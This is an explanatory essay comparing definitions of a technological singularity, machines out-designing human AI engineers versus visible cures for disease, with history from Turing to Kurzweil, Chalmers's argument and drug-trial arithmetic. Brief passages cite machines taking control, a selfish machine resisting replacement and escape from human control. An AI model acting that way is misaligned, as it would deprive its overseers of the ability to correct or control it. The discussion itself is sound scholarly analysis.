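# Should Humans Build AI That Designs Better AI Than They Can, and What Would Count as a Singularity?

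## What people have meant by a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which machines more capable than people would advance technology faster than people could follow. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value, as one divided by x does when x shrinks to zero. Writers agree on little beyond this sketch, and they disagree in particular about what would have to happen for a singularity to have arrived.

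On one view, which we call the narrow criterion, a singularity requires only that machines be better than people at designing the next generation of machines. We call the point at which they become better the design threshold. On the rival view, which we call the disease test, a singularity should bring achievements in the world, such as understanding and curing human disease.

The choice matters because the two could come years apart. Designing an artificial intelligence (AI) system is mostly work on computers, whereas a new treatment has to be tested in laboratories and then in patients, and some diseases take decades to develop. A machine could therefore design AI better than any living engineer while hospitals remained much as they are now, and a government that used cures as its signal could miss the change for years. Cures could also come first, if people used AI as a good tool for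 treating disease without ever having a machine that could design its own replacement.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, discussed the two conditions together in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that people still died of disease, but that AI tools were already helping to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". A year later he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund much the same that October, and wrote in his newsletter that it was evident the early stages had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making such claims had defined the word.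 He went through several definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and found that the world met none of them. Altman was plainly wrong by the disease test, but whether he was right by the narrow criterion depends only on facts about AI research.

People can agree on what would count as a singularity and still disagree about whether it has begun. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the business writer Steven Boykey Sidley set aside AI's advances in drug discovery and mathematics and asked whether an AI model would design and write its own next version with only limited human oversight. He thought this had started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted the same test but disagreed that it had.

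### The word and its history

The idea is older than the word "singularity". In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces the passage, in which the machines sharpen their wits by conversing with one another but do not design their successors.

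Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann* as a memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician. In it he recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. Later writers usually quote the phrase as von Neumann's, but Ulam gave no date for the conversation and didn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so it is uncertain how much of the wording is von Neumann's.

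The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines that design machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he claimed that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the idea. By his own account, he first spoke of a technological singularity on a panel in 1982, and his January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He was complaining partly as a novelist that once minds greater than human ones shape events, a writer can no longer work out what happens next. He compared this barrier to the centre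 of a black hole.

Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called superhuman intelligence, whether or not it came from AI, the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary progress, which would yield only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

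Vinge also imagined a future in which the singularity never arrives. Computer hardware stops improving because people never manage to automate the design work that further improvement requires. The machines they already have are very powerful, and people probably regard the period as a golden age, but it is also the end of progress. This scenario bears directly on the choice between the two criteria because it has splendid results but no singularity, and it lacks automated design.

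The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to its largest audience and gave it its broadest meaning. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) described technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, called it a future period in which fast change transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of its opening years. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with their machines around 2045. He also promised that people would live as long as they wanted, which is the closest precursor to the disease test. Kurzweil added that growth would stay finite throughout, and would look like a mathematical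 singularity only to people who could not keep up with it.

### Three meanings

By 2007, these writers had used "singularity" for at least three different claims, and Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished them.

Vinge's version of the singularity is a point past which prediction fails. The strong form of the argument is that predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart, just as anyone who could reliably predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play at its level. Unpredictability is a poor test of whether a singularity has happened, because it depends on who is predicting and what they are predicting, and because people might pass the point without noticing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared it to falling into a black hole, where the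 traveller crosses the boundary of no return and everything still seems the same as before.

The idea of a singularity as a feedback loop comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, and some technology can in turn improve intelligence. In the strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Observers can look for such a loop by going into a laboratory and finding out who is doing what, but no comparable inspection would reveal whether the future had become unforeseeable. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a newspaper guide of July 2026, held that either a system is improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't. That is a little too neat, since people and machines can share design work in any proportion.

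Kurzweil's version is a general acceleration of technology, in which each advance supplies the tools for the next. But steady exponential growth has no special moment. From any point on the curve, the stretch ahead looks steep and the stretch behind looks flat, as Altman observed while arguing that the singularity happens bit by bit. Dating a singularity therefore requires either adding a threshold or claiming growth fast enough to pass every finite level before some finite date.

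Yudkowsky argued that the three claims support one another in their mild forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. Suppose a forecaster predicts the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the claim that the future after such AI is unpredictable. It also assumes that minds running at the speed of electronics would keep to a pace that human engineers set.

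The narrow criterion belongs with the feedback-loop meaning of a singularity. It requires machines that design AI better than people do, but not the intelligence explosion that Good predicted would follow. Whether one would follow is an empirical question.

### How developers make a new AI system

The leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions with at least billions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by correcting them repeatedly over enormous quantities of data. Humans trying to design a better machine therefore work mostly on the layout of the network, the choice of data and the training procedure.

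A new system starts when a researcher suspects that a different layout, a different rule for making corrections or a different mixture of data would give better results for the same cost. Engineers turn the idea into code that describes the network, splits its arithmetic among many thousands of chips and keeps track of every piece. Others prepare the data by collecting text, computer programs, images and recordings, removing duplicates and rubbish, and adding material that specialists or older AI systems have written for the purpose.

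The team then runs small experiments, training one miniature network with the change and another without it, and compares the results. Many ideas fail here. Others help only small networks, so researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes to try to judge whether the gain will hold for large ones. Much of the skill in the field is choosing which experiments to run, because researchers always have more ideas than they have the chips to test.

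The changes that survive go into one long training run. For a system that works with language, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program measures the error and slightly adjusts every number in the network to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text, for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers train it further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers and then have it attempt tasks. A person, a checking program or another AI system scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, staff and outside evaluators measure what the system can do, look for dangerous abilities, and check whether it behaves as its makers want. Their findings inform the next round of ideas.

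AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI, from ideas, code and data to experiments, training runs and testing. Most of it is digital, so an AI system that can read, write and run programs does not need a body to propose an idea, write the code, clean the data or interpret an experiment. Experiments and training runs are calculations, but they use compute, the hardware and computing time needed to train and run AI systems and test ideas. Compute depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which have to be physically built or generated. People also still supply some of the examples and scores, take part in some of the tests, decide what "better" should mean, and approve the spending and the release.

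Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly separates software from hardware, with distinct feedback loops for AI software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that automation will reach the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each cycle takes only as long as training a new model, while increasing chip production requires building new factories.

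A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system largely designed or trained. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. It can be partial, with people still in the lead, which is why Altman could call the 2025 version "larval". The generation time is the time it takes to get from one system to the improved system it helps build. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, in which years of advances arrive in months or less. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion, and an explosion to superintelligence, but neither follows by definition, and self-improvement can also be slow or peter out.

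Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, offered readers outside the field the analogy of a 3D printer that could print its own, finer print head with no outside technology. He thought an AI system able to develop its own successor could exist within two years. The software loop falls slightly short of the analogy, because an AI system that designed a better one would still run on chips made in other people's factories.

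### What would count, and whether to do it

The people who shaped the idea of a singularity differed on whether anyone should build the machines that would bring it about. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) left open whether an explosion would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He opened his 1965 paper, however, by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge believed that competition would defeat any law against the technology, and counted human extinction among the possible results. Kurzweil looked forward to people gaining power over their own fates.

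Much of this disagreement concerns alignment, which means that an AI system has the goals and conduct its makers intend. In 1959, Good thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving humans. Altman gave social media feeds as an example of failed alignment, because their algorithms are excellent at keeping people scrolling but work against what those people want in the long run.

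A definition can also settle whether to build such AI before anyone has argued the question. Including the cure of human disease in the definition makes a singularity sound desirable, while including escape from human control makes it sound like something to prevent. The design threshold doesn't imply either answer, because a machine could pass it and then serve people well or badly, or its makers could switch it off soon afterward.

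## The view that better machine designers are enough

The case for the narrow criterion starts from I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which took up only three sentences of his 1965 paper. Written out in numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
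3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could do the same, and so could each machine after it.
6. If every machine does what it can, there will be an explosion of machine intelligence that leaves human intelligence far behind.

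Good stated the first three steps and the conclusion, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the reasoning in between in *The Singularity*. "Better" in steps 4 and 5 has to mean better at designing machines. If an ultraintelligent machine designed a superb weather forecaster that could do nothing else, the forecaster could not design a successor and the chain would end.

The argument also assumes that the machines will be willing to build their successors. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough for them to control.

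Step 1 is much stronger than the rest of the argument requires. It covers diagnosing illness, composing music and arguing in court, but from step 2 onward only machine design matters. If a machine were better than any person at designing machines and useless at everything else, steps 3 to 5 would still hold. The conclusion would then be only that people would fall far behind at design, and it would take a further argument to show that they had fallen behind at anything else.

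Good came close to this view in 1959, when he required only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. He immediately added that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, which doesn't follow from skill at designing machines alone.

Good's broad definition guarantees that the machine surpasses people at design, because it surpasses them at everything. Anyone who drops the other abilities from the definition has to assume that a machine could design AI well without them. If designing AI turned out to require nearly every human ability, any machine that met the narrow criterion would be ultraintelligent anyway.

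Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, stated the narrow version outright in his *FAI FAQ draft* (about 2011), part of a planned guide to "friendly AI". He imagined a machine that "surpasses human skill at designing artificial intelligences". The machine would then improve its own intelligence faster and better than humans could, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. One reader pointed out that this could be read as a comparison with humans improving human intelligence, and suggested saying that the machine would outdo humans at improving the machine. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, the neuroscientist Edward Boyden (2009) also thought that most visions of the singularity centred on machines intelligent enough to devise machines more intelligent than themselves.

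Muehlhauser and Chalmers, however, both used "singularity" for what would come after the design threshold, not for the threshold itself. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers defined it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence. The narrow criterion requires only that machines pass the threshold, not that this rapid increase follows. The best reason for adopting it is that at the threshold machines replace people as the best source of further progress in AI, which is a turning point however fast that progress is. But if machines passed the threshold, produced one slightly better generation and then got stuck, the criterion's supporters would have to say that a singularity had happened, although very little had changed.

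### From better designers to generally capable machines

Chalmers first set out the argument in terms of intelligence. He argued that people will build human-level AI and extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, which will then lead to superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as being as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, unless "defeaters" such as disasters, shortages, bans or lack of interest prevented them. This version works only if intelligence is a single quantity that we can compare between people and machines. Many researchers doubt that it is, so Chalmers rebuilt the argument around particular abilities.

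The rebuilt argument needs an ability that can raise itself, which he called G. His example was programming. It also needs some other ability that people care about, which he called H, such as a particular kind of reasoning. It has three premises:

- People can create systems that have more of G than people have.
- If one system has more of G than another, then the best system it can create also has more of G, in at least the same proportion. This is the proportionality thesis.
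- For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G high enough to bring it about.

The conclusion is that, without defeaters, both abilities will rise far beyond human levels.

Suppose people's programming ability is 1 and the best machine programmer they can build scores 1.1. Under the proportionality thesis, the best machine that this one can build must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can build, so it scores at least 1.21. The one after that scores at least 1.331. If the first machine has δ times the human level of G, the nth generation has at least δⁿ times that level. With δ at 1.1, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. The calculation doesn't give any dates because it doesn't specify how long each generation takes.

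Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the argument's most crucial assumption, and admitted that its truth depends on the scale used to measure ability. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold rise in ability might count as one extra point, so for any scale on which the argument succeeds there is almost certainly another on which it fails. The thesis is therefore interesting only on a scale that fits our ordinary sense of how much better one designer is than another. It would also fail if returns diminished from one generation to the next, one of the doubts David Thorstad raises in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

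Chalmers noted that the chain could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, so long as it could design a better one, although he thought it unclear whether any such system would exist. His point supports the narrow criterion, which does not require the machines to be generally clever.

The premise about H extends the argument from better designers to generally capable machines. Most abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, do not by themselves enable a machine to build another machine that is better at them. Medical ability is the same, so we should expect an explosion in it only if it rises along with some other ability that does enable this. Chalmers considered whether abilities are linked in this way a substantive open question.

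Suppose each generation of machines finds better layouts for neural networks and wastes fewer experiments than the last, but this skill doesn't carry over to medicine. By the forty-ninth generation, the machines are a hundred times better than people at designing AI but still worse than a junior doctor at choosing a treatment, so patients have noticed no difference. The singularity happened 48 generations ago by the narrow criterion, but it hasn't happened by the disease test.

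Chalmers answered this problem by arguing that the designers need not be good at medicine themselves if they can build other machines that are. He used happiness as an example. We have little reason to expect better designers to be happier, but somewhat more reason to expect them to be better at creating happy systems. This makes it unlikely that an explosion in design ability would leave everything else unchanged.

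But it doesn't make the cures automatic. Somebody has to want the medical machine and supply the patient records and trial results it would learn from, which medicine produces slowly. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make any explosion an interesting one. He thought that if anything did prevent an explosion, it would most likely be people or machines choosing not to build the next system.

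### Better than whom, and at what cost

"Better than people at designing machines" doesn't specify whether the machine must be better than one person or a group. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever, and Chalmers compared his with the most intelligent human. But large organisations build modern AI systems, which leaves a gap in step 4 of Good's argument. A machine that designs better than any single engineer doesn't necessarily design better than the organisation that built it, so it may not be able to design anything better than itself.

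Some later writers have used a higher standard. Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* considered an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), measured superintelligence against large organisations of humans.

The comparison also does not specify how much the machine's work may cost or whether people may help with it. People rarely design anything unaided. A commenter on Muehlhauser's draft objected that humans had not designed computers on their own for decades, and were instead working in a partnership with machines in which the human share gradually shrinks.

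Three imaginary systems show how much these differences can matter. Suppose the task is to reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. Suppose also that the best engineer in the world, working alone for a year at a cost of $1 million, can cut it by 5 percent, and that the whole field of AI research, working for a year with ordinary software at a cost of $20 billion, can cut it by two-thirds.

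| System | Cut achieved in a year | Cost | Human help | Better than the best engineer? | Better than the whole field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10% | $500,000 | None | Yes, at half the cost | No |
| Birch | 75% | $200 billion | None | Yes, at an enormous cost | Yes, at ten times the cost |
| Cedar | 80% | $10 billion | 500 researchers choose its experiments and reject its bad ideas | Only with help; alone it manages 2% | Only with help, at half the cost |

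The makers of all three systems could truthfully announce that their system had beaten humans at designing AI. Alder is as good as an outstanding human colleague, and a company can run as many copies of it as it likes. The field's budget would pay for 40,000 copies, but if they all thought of the same improvement, they would contribute no more than one copy would. Whether they would outdo the field therefore depends on how often they had different ideas.

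Birch has the most impressive ability but would change very little at first, because nobody would pay ten times as much for a slightly better result. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, Birch would become cheaper than the human field within two years. The researchers also warned that more advanced systems might need much more computing, in which case Birch's successors could be as expensive as Birch was.

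Cedar would speed up progress the most, but its makers would still need the 500 researchers. If the commenter is right that the human role will shrink, then systems like Cedar will come first, and it may be hard to say when people stopped being necessary.

For Good's chain to continue without human designers, a machine has to outdo the whole group that designed it, without their help and at a price someone will pay. The full design threshold therefore requires Birch's ability at a cost closer to Cedar's. Alder passes only a weaker version that requires outdoing a single expert, and Cedar passes only one that allows human help.

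### Whether smarter software needs a science of the brain

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that the right software could cause a singularity. But they argued that nobody would be able to write that software for a very long time.

They were answering Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. They pointed out that his law of accelerating returns was a projection of past trends, not a law of physics, and that such projections can stop holding. They also said that faster computers would only run today's software faster. Smarter software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011), which science had only begun to develop.

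Allen and Greaves expected such understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep making their theories more complicated. Their main example was the brain. In the passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at it, the more variation they find among its neurons. Excerpts in *Existential risk from AI* show that they also thought breakthroughs were too irregular to follow a schedule.

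*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by the research group AI Impacts, lists three ways people could get the software under Allen and Greaves's argument: developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045. They expected duplication to still require brain science, because even a good scan doesn't settle how the parts behave. AI research seemed far from its goal, and they thought the complexity brake also applied to building from scratch. AI Impacts found the argument too qualitative to evaluate. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, it is hard to say whether researchers will reach it by a given date without some measure of the speed and the distance.

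Believers in an intelligence explosion could share the premise about the brain. Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Part of his 1965 paper presents a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning.

The replies came within days. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. He defended his trends by comparing them to the behaviour of a gas, which is predictable even though the path of each particle is not. As engineers approached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, pressure grew to find another technology.

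Kurzweil argued that there was less to understand about the brain than Allen supposed. The genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, yet the brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns. This is a fair point about the quantity of information, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, since even a short computer program can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil also still wanted to learn in detail how neurons and brain modules work, as a source of methods for AI. His better answer to Allen, made almost in passing, was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

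Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise, arguing that people can build a working model of something they do not understand. He had in mind the duplication route, in which brain scanners would keep improving until a computer could simulate a brain in enough detail for the simulation to think. This was open to the objection that a scan doesn't explain how the parts behave. Cannon answered that scanners would come to record activity as well as structure. A commenter in an online discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence.

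AI development since 2011 has supported Cannon's principle without following his route. Developers built AI from scratch, and because training sets a network's numbers automatically, nobody has to know in advance how a person would do the task. In 2010, Chalmers thought that machine learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce human-level AI if anything could, partly because evolution had already produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight.

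Genewein and colleagues report that over the last decade, the computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in hardware by about 2.5. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying these gives a yearly gain of about elevenfold, which they round down to ten.

Kurzweil's hardware trend continued, but it was the smallest of the three factors. Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware would not be enough, but wrong about where better software would come from. Most of the improvement in algorithms came from many small changes and a few larger breakthroughs. Neural networks loosely borrow an idea from the brain, but researchers developed them without first having a science of cognition.

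Software made this way has since produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and improved the circuits of chips in production, which is itself machine design. Understanding may even come afterwards. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* suggests that if developers did build a general AI, they could learn from it how intelligence works.

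A defender of Allen and Greaves could reply that none of these achievements amounts to having a human mind. That would be a reasonable answer to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI, but it doesn't address the narrow criterion, which requires only skill at designing AI.

The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself. Algorithms have improved steadily, which seems to count against this, but Genewein and colleagues also describe unprecedented numbers of researchers and amounts of money and computing going into the field. If steady improvement requires rapidly growing effort, each further step is getting harder to find.

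## The view that a singularity must show in the world, with disease as the test

Supporters of the disease test say that machines designing better machines would not amount to a singularity if life outside the AI companies stayed the same. The word has usually meant a break in human history, as it did for Ulam and Kurzweil, and it is hard to see such a break if people keep dying of the same diseases at the same ages.

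People outside AI companies can also check this test, because anyone can count deaths. The companies hold most of the evidence about who designs their systems, and they may gain from announcing that their machines have overtaken their engineers. A decline in disease is a better sign than profits or patents, because nearly everyone wants it and nobody can defeat disease without dealing with the physical world.

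### Why thinking is not enough

The technology writer Kevin Kelly set out this view in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was mocking a scenario in which such an AI works out how to design artificial proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of molecule-sized machinery a few days later.

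Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like this "thinkism". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking, because nobody has yet collected the data that would settle it. Collecting it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell might run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which would run no faster than before.

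Part of the scenario has since come true in a way that supports him. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of natural proteins so well that two of its makers shared a Nobel Prize. But it learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and the molecular machinery described in the scenario has not followed.

Thinkism works less well as an objection to the narrow criterion. AI researchers need experiments too, but they run them on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI research, where AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones speed up their own progress, with biology, where they might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. So Kelly's argument gives us a reason to expect better machine designers well before cures, but not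 to doubt that the designers will come.

Kelly also predicted that the promised immortality would not arrive, that unforeseen benefits would come instead, and that people would eventually look back and decide that this had been the singularity. The disease test would miss such a singularity because it depends on a benefit named in advance.

Machine designers also have the advantage that people made the thing they are trying to improve. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, who had been ill with prostate cancer, complained that drug companies produced very little compared with his own industry. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug research, objected to the comparison, which became known as the "Grove fallacy". Scientific American's *How to Engineer Biology* quotes him as saying that engineers built semiconductors from the ground up, which helps in understanding them, while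 biologists began studying life "after it had a few billion years head start".

Neural networks fall somewhere between chips and bodies. Nobody fully understands how a large trained network works, but its makers can copy it exactly, read every number in it, and switch off one part and run it again, which no doctor can do with a patient.

Vijay Pande, the biotechnology investor who wrote the article, quoted Lowe to disagree with him. Pande argued that people can design tools to use on the body without having designed the body itself. In CAR-T therapy, for example, doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. He added that the cost of reading a genome had fallen more than a millionfold in two decades.

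He is right about the tools, but cheaper tools have not so far made drugs cheaper to develop. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the name that the industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues gave in 2012 to the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research. The fall continued while laboratory techniques became far more efficient.

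A new drug has little effect on disease until regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. In their example from medicine, some people claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the second group should also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers or by changing how regulators work.

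They were not trying to define a singularity, but their argument both supports the disease test and raises a problem for it. It explains why ability inside a laboratory is not the same as change outside it. But if institutions determine the pace of change, the test measures institutions as well as machines. Under the test, a country that banned all new drugs could never have a singularity, whatever its computers could do. A supporter could accept this and say that a turning point in human history has to happen through human institutions, but that answer doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the machines can do.

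### From an idea to a treated patient

In an AI experiment, researchers can make two small networks identical except for the change they are testing. Patients differ in their genes, age, diet, other illnesses and luck, and some would get better anyway. To test a drug, doctors therefore have to assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a placebo, then compare the two groups' average results.

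The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how well the drug works. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is 16 × (s/d)², where d is the average difference the drug makes and s is the spread between patients (their standard deviation). This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d. If the drug's effect is half as large as the spread, each group needs 64 patients. If it is a tenth as large, each group needs 1,600.

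Researchers also have to test a drug on cells and animals, which often respond differently from people, before they give it to patients. When an idea in AI research fails, the team deletes the network and loses some computing time, but a bad drug can kill somebody. The first human trials therefore use small doses and few volunteers, and each later trial waits for the results of the one before.

The disease then takes time to respond. Psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, can clear within months, and doctors can see whether it has. A trial of a drug for lung scarring takes about a year to show a reliable difference between groups, and proving that a drug against ageing lengthens life could take decades. More computing power does not shorten any of these waits. Researchers can sometimes measure a stand-in, such as a chemical in the blood that changes before the patient's health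 does, but they first need evidence that improving the stand-in improves the patient's health.

Finally, somebody has to make the treatment and give it to people. Chan and colleagues compare vaccines with the viruses they protect against. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while a vaccine needs factories, transport and an injection for each person. Hospitals can also find that a product works less well than its makers hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases.

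### What happens if discovery takes no time

Suppose a drug goes through the stages below. The numbers are round and roughly typical of the industry, and for simplicity every drug passes its animal tests.

| Stage | What happens | Years | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body and find a molecule that acts on it | 4 | |
| Animal tests | They check that it looks safe enough to give to people | 1 | 100% |
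| Phase I | A small group of volunteers takes it, mainly to test safety | 2 | 50% |
| Phase II | Patients take it, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose | 3 | 30% |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3 | 60% |
| Review | Regulators decide whether to approve it | 1 | 90% |

The last two rows match a current case. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, began a Phase III trial of its lung drug rentosertib in September. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, if all goes well.

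A drug that passes every stage takes 14 years to develop. If an AI chose the target and designed the molecule in an afternoon, the drug would still take ten years, all spent on testing and review.

Raising the success rate does nothing more for that drug, because it was going to succeed anyway. The benefit comes from avoiding drugs that fail. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter Phase I reach patients (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9), so a company that tries one drug after another against a disease will need about 12 attempts on average. If discovery is instant, an average attempt lasts about five years, because many drugs fail early. The expected wait for a working drug is then 62 years.

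| | Years for a drug that succeeds | Average years if a company tries one drug after another |
|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 14 | 112 |
| Instant discovery | 10 | 62 |
| Instant discovery, and 60% pass Phase II | 10 | 34 |
| Instant discovery, and nothing fails | 10 | 10 |

Companies can also test many drugs at once. If 30 were in trials together and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one is approved within ten years would be about 92 percent. The outcomes often aren't independent, because drugs for the same disease may be based on the same mistaken idea about its cause.

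An AI that predicted well which drugs would work in people would therefore be worth more than one that produced candidates faster. Scannell has long argued that the most important thing in drug research is how well laboratory and animal tests predict what happens in patients. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he warns that feeding an AI data from poor biological models only lets it produce wrong answers faster.

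None of this gets a drug to patients in less than ten years. For that, the trials themselves would have to change.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, accepted most of these obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) but still expected AI to transform the world. He imagined "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He took "the Singularity" to mean that such AI would transform the world in seconds or days, and he rejected that idea.

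He asked what a task needs besides intelligence. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, the benefit of extra intelligence may be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, or the laws of physics. He considered the first three the main obstacles in biology, with human constraints mattering later, at the trials. He also thought that intelligence would gradually make it possible to get around some of these limits, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on live animals.

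He then argued that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. These are mainly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guessed that about one such major discovery happens each year, and that together they account for more than half of all progress. Powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

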